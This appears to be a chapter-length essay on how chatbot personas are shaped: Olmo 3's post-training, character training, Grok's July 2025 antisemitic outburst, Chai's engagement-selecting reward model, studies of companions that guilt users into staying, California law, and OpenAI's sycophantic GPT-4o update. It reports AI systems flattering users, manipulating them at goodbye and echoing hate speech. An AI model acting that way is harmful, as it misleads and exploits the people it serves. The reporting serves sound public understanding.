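The assistant's manner comes first from the models that wrote its example replies. Besides DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, these include Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, which wrote much of the mathematics and code in the first round. Models trained on other models' replies can also pick up the wrong name, so Ettinger and colleagues removed replies that mention other developers and included 290 examples about Olmo's identity in the reasoning data. They note that keeping a model's identity correct takes a lot of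 work when so much of its data comes from other models. They also filtered out reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

Judge models tend to prefer longer replies, and larger models write longer ones, so training on both kinds of preference pair made Olmo 3 wordy. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen reply was more than 500 tokens (several paragraphs) longer than the rejected one. For chat, the developers kept only pairs whose replies differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores somewhat at first, but the less wordy model did better after reinforcement learning.

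The developers applied their own taste mainly when choosing between checkpoints. They ran a "vibe test" on each candidate, asking it a set of questions and reading the answers. They almost always preferred the more concise model in these tests. For the last stage, they started from two candidates, the one with the best average score and another that scored slightly lower but made a better impression.

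Beyond these steps, companies also design the assistant's character, which they call character training. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that academic researchers had hardly studied this. The paper presents the first open version of the method and tests it on three popular open-weight models with eleven personas, including a humorous, a deeply caring and a malevolent one. The method builds on Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles, rather than a human rater, guides how a model revises and judges replies. It adds "introspective" data, synthetic text in which the model reflects on itself.

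Maiya and colleagues report that this shaped the persona more effectively, and with more control, than a system prompt or activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs. They measured the result by revealed preferences, meaning what the model chooses rather than what it says about itself. This matters because a model can easily learn to describe itself as caring without behaving any differently. They were also able to train in a malevolent persona, which shows that the method itself does not favour a good character.

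### Whether user engagement enters the recipe

Many of the requests used to train Olmo 3 come from real users, but those users' reactions to the replies play no part in the training. Nothing in the recipe that Ettinger and colleagues describe depends on how long people talked, whether they came back or whether they clicked a thumbs-up. The person with the flat loaf contributes the question, and models write and judge the answers. Models also wrote the follow-up messages in the preference pairs with several turns.

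The developers limited the users' influence. They capped WildChat at 35% of the requests in their basic preference mixture, and wrote in a footnote that anyone who had read these requests for a month would do the same. Role-play was so common in the chat data for reinforcement learning that one character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in a set of about 58,000 requests. They limited each character to ten appearances. A company that wanted to maximise the time users spent chatting might have used the same requests to decide what to train for.

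Users' preferences can still influence the model indirectly. The developers decided to make a quick, direct chat model partly because research on ChatGPT's use had found that people mostly want things like advice and information. In an appendix that imitates a chatbot's style, they also admit to having an incentive to do well on AlpacaEval "even if we don't like it", because a small laboratory needs the attention that a good score brings.

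Anyone can read the replies that GPT-4.1 wrote for Olmo 3, but OpenAI has not published the data it used to train GPT-4.1. If users' approval helped shape GPT-4.1's manner, some of that manner could have passed to Olmo 3 through the example replies, and Olmo 3's records would not show it.

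## Grok in July 2025: a system prompt that asked for engaging replies

A company can also ask for engaging replies in the system prompt. For about sixteen hours in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, ran on instructions that included the words "keep it engaging". During that time it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks on Musk's social network X. xAI blamed three lines of the instructions.

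People use Grok on X by tagging it in a post, and it replies in public. The model receives xAI's instructions and what other users have written in the thread.

### The days around July 8

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after the bot had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. The company said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, as the PolitiFact reporter Madison Czopek recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for "politically incorrect" but true statements to train it on. Many of the statements they sent were false.

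On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". The next day, Grok wrote that Jewish people dominate the leadership of Hollywood studios and linked this to content that some see as "subversive", according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). xAI added new instructions to the published prompt only on Sunday evening, as The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025). The instructions were to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if these are "well substantiated".

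xAI made a second, unannounced change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7. The company later said that an update to the software around the bot had added outdated instructions to the model's input. On Tuesday, Grok replied to posts about a troll account that used the name Cindy Steinberg and had called children killed in the Texas floods "future fascists". It remarked on the surname with "every damn time", an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m.

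NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the behaviour to a line about political incorrectness published on Sunday, which xAI removed on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Musk instead wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the same day and published its full explanation late on Friday.

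### The lines xAI blamed

*Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces xAI's statement with the whole set of added instructions. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and admitting to guesses. Others described Grok as "maximally based" and extremely sceptical of mainstream authority. xAI said it had run "multiple ablations", which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changes. It blamed these three:

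- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already says.

According to the statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also quotes, these lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" to make its replies engaging. They also led it to reinforce any leanings already in the thread, including hate speech. xAI deleted all the added lines, not just these three. It then tested the repaired bot on simulations of the threads that had set off the offensive replies, and added more monitoring.

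xAI gave the conclusion of its ablations but no figures for how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line. Outsiders could not easily repeat the work either. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025), pointed out that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. This is consistent with xAI's account of old instructions slipping in through other software. But it also means that the published prompt did not show what Grok was running on when it mattered most. xAI was updating the public copy by hand.

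The request for engagement came only from the prompt. Nothing in xAI's account suggests that the company had measured which replies kept people reading and trained Grok on the results. Grok's replies therefore depended on the patterns it had learned in training for how people write engaging replies to a given post, and in a thread full of abuse, the most likely reply may be more abuse. The same added instructions told Grok to stick to "truth-seeking and neutrality", evidently without much effect.

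### Whether the prompt is the whole explanation

xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". There is some support for this, since the company said that no other service running on its Grok models was affected. If the weights alone had produced the hateful replies, they should have shown up elsewhere too.

Grok's weights may also have contributed to the behaviour that the prompt set off. The three lines don't mention Jews or Hitler. Some of that material came from the threads, where neo-Nazi accounts were goading the bot, but Grok could also explain what "every damn time" meant when users asked. An ablation on one model can show that the behaviour in that model depended on a line of the prompt. Measuring how much Grok's own training contributed would require giving the same instructions and threads to other companies' models, and xAI reported no such comparison.

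The Hollywood posts are the best evidence that xAI's explanation is incomplete, because they came before both Sunday's prompt change and Monday's update. eWeek reports that as recently as June, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic. Something may have changed between June and July 5, perhaps an unpublished prompt or the model, or a leading question may have drawn a different answer. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in Click2Houston's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok gets an update* (2025), thought it likely that xAI had quietly started using Grok 4 and would need to retrain it. That conflicts with xAI's account, but Ringer offered it as a guess before the company had explained anything.

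Musk's idea that Grok was too compliant doesn't fully explain its behavior either. CBS News found that Grok several times wrote that it had misidentified "Cindy Steinberg", then returned to making antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation. A bot that only mirrored its user should have dropped the subject once the user objected.

Several commentators suggested that training on X posts could have contributed to Grok's replies. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that chatbots' models are generally first trained on unfiltered online data, so Grok was not unusual in having seen such material. Post-training normally makes a model unlikely to reproduce it. Little is public about xAI's post-training, and the available evidence is mixed. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*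 describes internal instructions for data labellers to mark examples of "woke ideology", but also to avoid racism and antisemitism.

The theory that a model infers a character from its context could explain why a few lines in the prompt had such a large effect. Someone on X who distrusts mainstream authority, enjoys offending the politically correct and matches the tone of an angry thread is a recognisable type, and in a model's training data that type often has other opinions that xAI never wrote into the prompt. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on Grok. The prompt was probably the immediate cause of the outburst on July 8, but it seems unlikely to have had this effect without tendencies already in the model's weights.

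In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress asked the company what it does to keep antisemitic content out of its training data. They also wrote that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour.

### What editing a prompt does

An edit to the system prompt affects every user from the next reply onwards, and deleting the new text undoes it because the model's weights haven't changed. This makes prompt edits useful in an emergency, and OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's system prompt as a stopgap in April 2025. But the same speed makes it easy to release a bad instruction that affects millions of people without much testing.

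xAI kept editing. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, records an addition from July 12: "You never parrot the crap from context." Another new line told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". On July 15, xAI brought back the permission to be politically incorrect, so the company evidently didn't consider that line the main culprit.

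The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper tested the effect of such edits. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's programming interface, using system prompts from different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the May prompt declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. The version xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't use these prompts, gave much more neutral answers.

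But xAI's control over Grok's answers was crude. By July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). If xAI wanted a general shift to the right, it got one on government and the economy, but answers on abortion and discrimination tended to move left.

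Deleting a line from a system prompt doesn't remove what the bot has already published. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI explained that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views when asked for its opinion, although nothing in its official prompt told it to. xAI adjusted the prompt again to address both problems.

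Users generally can't tell whether a company has edited the prompt or replaced the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how chatbots judge pseudoscience, reports that a "silent system update" changed Grok's behaviour in November 2025, during data collection. The study could record the difference only because it already had answers from before the update.

### A prompt compared with a small training set

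Grok's case makes prompts look very powerful, but they can be surprisingly weak at setting an ordinary speaking style. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, wanted models to answer questions in language that sounds natural when read aloud. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write 10,000 questions and casually worded answers from Wikipedia articles, and kept 1,000 of them for testing. To measure style they used the Flesch reading-ease score:

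F = 206.835 − 1.015 · (words / sentences) − 84.6 · (syllables / words)

Shorter sentences and shorter words give a higher score. The training answers had to reach 75, and a model's reply counted as conversational if it reached 60.

All the models started as instruct models. The untuned ones received a detailed system prompt with instructions to use a natural spoken tone, write at most four sentences and score above 60, while the tuned ones received only a short request for a conversational tone.

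| Model | Detailed prompt, no tuning | Short prompt, tuned on 100 examples | Short prompt, tuned on 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4% | 90.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6% | 90.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (settings that did best with 100 examples) | 21.6% | 95.1% | 97.6% |

The tuned models' answers stayed at least as close in meaning to the reference answers, so they did not seem to lose content by adopting the new style. Marquardt and Brule write that most configurations passed 90% with just 100 examples. That isn't true of the small Llama model, which passed 90% in only 3 of the 18 combinations of settings they tried. In one of the others, 100 examples made almost no difference.

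The comparison is also somewhat unfair to prompting. Marquardt and Brule used the same score to select the training answers and grade the results, and a model can't easily calculate that score while writing. Untuned GPT-4o mini explained a software tool in three short, clear sentences but scored only 34, because words like "integrating" and "efficiently" have many syllables. The tuned version wrote that the tool "just automates the boring stuff" and scored 75. Marquardt and Brule also tried only one detailed prompt, without example answers, though the URIAL prompt worked because of its examples. Their sponsor, Restack, sells software for running fine-tuned models.

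Still, other work finds that prompts are an unreliable way to set style. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), models followed a checkable rule in the system prompt, such as a limit of 80 words, in 86% of conversations. Adding a description of a personal style below the rule reduced compliance to 58%, and explicitly stating that the rule took priority raised it only to 66%. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates speakers in civic debates, found that untuned models need detailed prompts to stay in character, while simple prompts can be enough for fine-tuned models.

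These results are compatible with what happened to Grok, because a prompt can make an unusual behaviour more common without producing a desired one consistently. Marquardt and Brule wanted every reply to change, so a prompt that worked 29% of the time had failed. For Grok, a small share of hateful replies was enough to cause a scandal. Nobody outside xAI knows what share of its replies on July 8 were hateful.

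### Companions with instructions to keep people talking

xAI has also asked for engagement on purpose. After the July incident, Grok's website exposed the prompts for a number of its characters, as 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported. They included a therapist, a doctor and Ani, a romantic anime character. The prompt for a "crazy conspiracist" describes someone who spends a lot of time on the forum 4chan, is suspicious of everything and sincerely believes his own theories. It then gives the instruction: "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate."

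xAI had said on X that "keep it engaging" was one of the lines that caused the trouble. The prompt for the conspiracist deliberately includes a similar request, along with instructions to say things that most people would consider crazy. But a prompt gives the model no information about which follow-up questions keep people talking. To provide that information, a company has to collect data on how users respond and use it to train or select its models.

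## Chai: a chatbot selected for keeping people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. By early 2023 it had millions of daily users, and their behaviour gave the company plenty of data on which replies kept a conversation going. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an unusually open account of optimising for engagement, explaining how Chai used this data to choose its chatbot's replies.

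The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels and other literature. Training on ordinary dialogue datasets had produced bland replies. From fiction, the model learned how characters talk rather than how an assistant answers questions. A prompt then assigned it a particular character to play.

### Conversation length, retries and return

Chai mainly wanted users to come back. In a blog post, Chai Research describes day-30 retention as its "north star" metric:

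day-30 retention = (new users who send at least one message on day 30) / (all new users who joined on day 0)

Each test of this takes a month, and a bad model can drive users away in the meantime. For quicker tests, the company used the mean conversation length:

MCL(D) = (1 / |D|) · Σ |C|

Here D is a set of conversations, |D| is how many there are, and |C| is the number of exchanges in conversation C. Conversations of 4, 6 and 20 exchanges have a mean length of 10. A third metric used a button that lets users ask for a different reply:

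RetryRate(D) = (1 / |R|) · Σ G(r)

R is the set of all the chatbot's replies in those conversations, and G(r) is 1 if the user asked for another version of reply r and 0 otherwise.

Average conversation length was hard to measure reliably because a few conversations were extremely long. On one day in October 2022, half of about 531,000 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but one in a thousand had more than 5,000, so the average depended heavily on how many of these long ones were in the sample. Irvine and colleagues therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This is statistically reasonable, but their results for conversation length leave out the longest sessions, where it is most important to know the effect of making a chatbot harder to leave.

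There was also a spike at exactly 70 messages, the daily limit for people who didn't pay. Anyone who wanted to keep chatting had to subscribe or wait until the next day, so the company had a direct financial interest in longer conversations.

### Labelling a conversation without asking anyone

Chai took its labels from what users did, whereas OpenAI had paid contractors to rank replies for InstructGPT. According to Chai Research, the app served over 70 million replies a day, which yielded about 14 million retries and 6 million ends of conversations. The company also argued that hired raters would judge engagement inaccurately and with bias, because it is harder to judge than accuracy or helpfulness.

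The first kind of label depends on whether the user goes on writing. In a conversation with N replies, reply i gets the label

yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ N − K, and 0 otherwise

A reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least K more messages after it. With K = 1, every reply except the last one counts. The second kind of label is 1 if the user did not ask for another version of the reply and 0 if they did.

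Suppose a user plays a sea adventure with a pirate captain, who gives five replies:

| The captain's reply | What the user does next | Goes on writing (K = 1) | Goes on writing (K = 2) | No retry | Both (K = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks where to sail | Names an island | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Describes a storm | Asks about the crew | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Describes the storm again | Asks for another version, then plays on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
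| 4. Finds a map | Says goodnight | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Says goodnight | Closes the app | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The combined label in the last column worked best for bringing users back. It counts the map and the goodnight as failures, though the user may have stopped because they were tired. Some of this noise averages out over millions of conversations, because people get tired whatever the chatbot writes. But replies to a goodbye nearly always come at the end of a conversation, so a model trained on these labels could learn to give a plain "goodnight" a low score and a reply that gets the user to stay a high one. Irvine and colleagues did not examine this.

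Nothing in the paper measures whether a reply is true or whether the conversation did the user any good. If the captain had told the user that rum cures scurvy, the labels and metrics would be the same.

### Choosing one reply out of several

Chai used the labels to train a reward model, which reads the recent conversation and a possible reply, and estimates how likely the reply is to be engaging:

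R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | rᵢ and the conversation so far)

Most of the reward models were versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and the smallest had 124 million parameters. Each time the user wrote something, GPT-J drew N different replies at random, the reward model scored each of them, and the software showed the user the highest-scoring one. This method is called best-of-N selection. Chai normally used N = 4, so if the replies scored 0.62, 0.71, 0.85 and 0.58, the user saw only the third.

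GPT-J's weights don't change, so the pressure towards engagement comes entirely from a second model, which can be about fifty times smaller. A researcher who studied only GPT-J or the characters' prompts would find no sign of this pressure. Marks and colleagues worried about a model that keeps users talking even though none of its characters has that goal. Chai built a simple version of this from two separate models.

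Drawing 8 replies instead of 4 lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, and drawing 16 instead of 4 lengthened them by 13.6%. But doubling the number of replies doubles the computation, and an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%. Chai Research could not test 32 replies because the app would have been too slow.

### What happened in the live tests

Irvine and colleagues tested each reward model on the app. They randomly assigned some users to the chatbot with the reward model and others to the same chatbot without it, then compared conversation lengths over at least twelve hours. For the most promising versions, they followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days.

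Training the reward model on more data made conversations much longer. A small GPT-2 reward model trained on about 125,000 labelled replies lengthened them by 9%. With 24 million replies, the gain was about 50%, though some of that came from showing the reward model more of the conversation and tuning its settings. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points, more than twice as much as making the reward model ten times larger. Few of Chai's competitors could have matched this without an equally popular app.

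The paper's abstract says that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, which "translates to" an increase of more than 30% in retention. These figures don't belong together. In the month-long test that produced the retention result, conversations were only 17% longer:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user goes on writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
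| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Another that barely lengthened them improved retention twice as much. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the second and third rows may not differ, but the first is probably lower than both. Keeping a user in a conversation and getting them to return the next month are evidently different goals, even though both count as engagement.

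*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found something similar in the records of Zo, an earlier chatbot from Microsoft. The 10% of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. These are only correlations, whereas Chai assigned its users at random.

Chai reports all its results as relative changes. If 10% of new users were still active on day 30 without the reward model, a 30% increase would bring this to 13%, but Irvine and colleagues don't give the actual share. The paper is also a company's report on its own product, and in a few places it has an "X" where a number should be. The large groups and random assignment are still fairly convincing evidence that selecting replies this way kept people talking and brought more of them back.

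Chai also tried training on user ratings. The app occasionally asks users to rate a reply from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings are four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. One that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%, so avoiding replies that users disliked seems to have mattered more than finding ones they loved. Ratings are much rarer than retries, so a lack of data may partly explain the weak result. Even so, Chai had little reason to rely on ratings when it could train on users' behavior.

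### From selecting replies to training on conversations

Irvine and colleagues described best-of-N as a first step. They planned a "data fly-wheel" that would repeatedly retrain both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations. This would change the chatbot's own weights to make engaging replies more likely, so deleting the reward model would no longer undo the effect.

Other researchers have since trained models on users' conversations for different purposes. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, presents two methods and tests them on conversations from WildChat, which also supplied many of Olmo 3's requests. The first method uses a user's follow-up message to guide a rewrite of an unsatisfactory reply. The second uses a reward model that takes into account the user's long-term history, which the paper calls a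 persona. Both methods made models better at following instructions and adapting to individual users, and similar feedback improved results on reasoning tests.

The first method learns from what users write, which is much more informative than whether they leave. A user who writes "No, I meant the 1998 film" explains what was wrong with the reply, while one who closes the app might be bored or satisfied. The second method is closer to Chai's, since it rewards what a particular person is likely to prefer. That person may not prefer the truth, and a reward model given that person's history could also learn to favor replies that avoid challenging certain opinions.

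### Whether people who keep talking enjoy it

Irvine and colleagues argue that a chatbot for casual conversation exists to be engaging and entertaining, so these are the right qualities to measure. This is reasonable for much of what people do on Chai, since someone who wants a pirate story doesn't need it to be factually accurate. The argument is less convincing for characters designed as mentors and friends, because people may ask them about real problems.

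The defence also depends on what Irvine and colleagues call a "simple assumption", that people talk for longer to a chatbot they find captivating. This may well be true, but the researchers infer the reverse, that a longer conversation is a sign of enjoyment. People can also stay because they are curious, annoyed or too polite to leave.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested this at the moment a user says goodbye. In their main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4, and then sent a farewell. People who got a friendly goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. Those who got the reply "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Clingy and threatening replies, including one in which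 Jessie grabs the user's arm and tells him he is not leaving, also kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did.

The extra time did not come from enjoyment. In a second experiment, people who got the "one more thing" reply were much more curious than those who got a normal goodbye, but they didn't look forward to continuing any more. After a 15-minute chat, they averaged 57 out of 100 on that question, against 58 for the normal goodbye. With the harsher replies, much of the extra writing came from anger. In the first experiment, three quarters of a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave. A measure like Chai's would have counted all of these messages as engagement.

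The participants were paid, and they had to talk to Jessie for a fixed time and then send a farewell from a short list. Even the longest stays averaged under two minutes, so we can infer little from the experiments about how such replies affect someone who has used a companion for months. But the experiments clearly show that a longer conversation isn't necessarily more enjoyable.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested real apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanges four messages with a companion and then says goodbye, and collected 200 replies from each of six apps. Two people judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

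| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five averaged 37.4%. De Freitas and colleagues had expected Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, to behave differently.

Chai had the lowest rate of the five, which is evidence against blaming such replies on optimising for conversation length alone. However, the audit took place about two years after Chai's paper, and the company may have changed its methods. An audit of replies also can't determine what causes them. A company might train for them or ask for them in a prompt, but a model trained on enough romance novels could also beg the user to stay because a lonely character would. On several of the apps, the researchers talked to whichever popular characters came up, so the choice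 of characters may have affected the rates too.

Companies have some reason to avoid the cruder tactics. In a survey experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed each of 1,137 people one of the replies and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 for a neutral goodbye, 74 for the grabbed arm and 43 for "one more thing", the reply that had kept people longest. These are stated intentions about an imaginary app, but if they are accurate, a company that cares only about retention would have no reason to remove the "one more thing" reply.

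### California's rules on companion chatbots

In 2025, California came close to restricting this kind of design by law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 243* (2025), describes the bill as it stood in July. The bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Read literally, that wording might have covered Chai's whole method.

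The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that this was a blanket restriction on speech. It also doubted, in a letter quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting what adults can use. By September, amendments had narrowed the bill considerably and removed its independent audits.

The law that Governor Newsom signed in October, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), omits the clause on engagement. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The law does not prohibit companies from training a reward model on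 conversation length, or from having a chatbot try to prolong the conversation when an adult says goodbye.

A second law, Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, goes much further for children. By default, it limits them to one hour per session and two hours a day with an operator's companion chatbots, and only a parent can change these limits (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from discouraging a child's breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or using excessive flattery. These rules would cover many of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues found. The law also limits how operators use children's personal information, which might keep some of the children's conversations out of training data.

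The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone. They expect the law to also cover some general-purpose chatbots, because its definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs, not on how the company markets it. The law takes effect in January 2027 and repeals the three-hour reminder, but most of the new duties don't begin until July. As written, it seems to leave California's minors without either protection for those six months. The law adds no limits on engagement for adults whose age an operator has confirmed.

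## ChatGPT in April 2025: an update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

Chai openly chose replies to keep people talking. OpenAI says it doesn't judge ChatGPT by how long people spend on it. Yet in April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so heavily that it withdrew the update within days. People who tried the update before its release had liked it.

ChatGPT's default model at the time was GPT-4o. After the update, one user showed it a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. It called the plan "genius" and, by the user's account, recommended investing $30,000 in it. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes much of the reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

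### A reward for thumbs-up

In its first, short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account, from May 2, explains how that feedback entered the training.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. The reward for reinforcement learning combined several signals, such as whether a reply was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's written rules, and whether users liked it. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns.

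The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI still considers this feedback useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Chai's star ratings had also helped mainly by weeding out replies that users disliked. But users tend to click thumbs-up on replies that agree with them, so rewarding a model for those clicks can make it agree with users more, even when they are wrong.

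OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company didn't explain what the signal measured or how much influence it lost. The update also included better memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. The developers had tested the changes separately, and each looked like an improvement. Testing one change at a time can miss a problem that appears only when the effects of several changes add up.

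OpenAI called this diagnosis an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The direct test would be to retrain the same model without the thumbs signal and see whether the flattery disappears, but neither of OpenAI's accounts includes such a result. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, is more definite. It reports that teams at OpenAI examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

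### Good test results and an uneasy tone team

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others on condition of anonymity. According to their article, engineers made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour with that of users who keep the old one. The version that did best became known inside the company as HH.

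| Check | What it measures | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Users' verdicts in the A/B test | Approval | Users liked it |
| Daily return in the A/B test | Engagement | Higher, according to four unnamed employees |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Tone, style and overall impression | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
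| A dedicated test for sycophancy | Whether the model flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't | Not part of the release process |

The first and last rows are closely related. A model can score well in mathematics and chat and still praise a terrible business plan, and OpenAI wasn't checking for this before releases. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as models that mirror the user and people who come to rely on them emotionally, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

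The two accounts differ most on the hands-on testing. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. It describes the decision as a choice between good numbers and a few subjective impressions. In the Times article, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, says the team thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees also say the team opened an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

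Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning before the release. All four sources are anonymous, and people whose advice a company ignored may remember giving a clearer warning than they did. OpenAI agrees that it went ahead because users had liked the update, and that this was "the wrong call".

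### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

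By Sunday, OpenAI had decided it couldn't leave the update in place. It edited the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced much of the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the older model, which took about 24 hours. Willison believes the edit removed the line "Try to match the user's vibe", but OpenAI has not confirmed this. If he is right, the system prompt had contributed to the flattery along with the weights. xAI later blamed a similar instruction, about reflecting a post's tone, for Grok's outburst.

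The restored version was a late-March update known internally as GG. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but it had a similar problem. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't restore an even earlier version because GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding.

This complicates OpenAI's explanation, because the company introduced the additional thumbs signal in April, too late to have caused sycophancy in a version from March. According to its first account, OpenAI had already been using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in some form, so user approval may have influenced the earlier versions too. The contractors or models that scored replies for other parts of the reward may also have given flattering replies higher scores. Either way, the April signal probably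 made an existing tendency much stronger.

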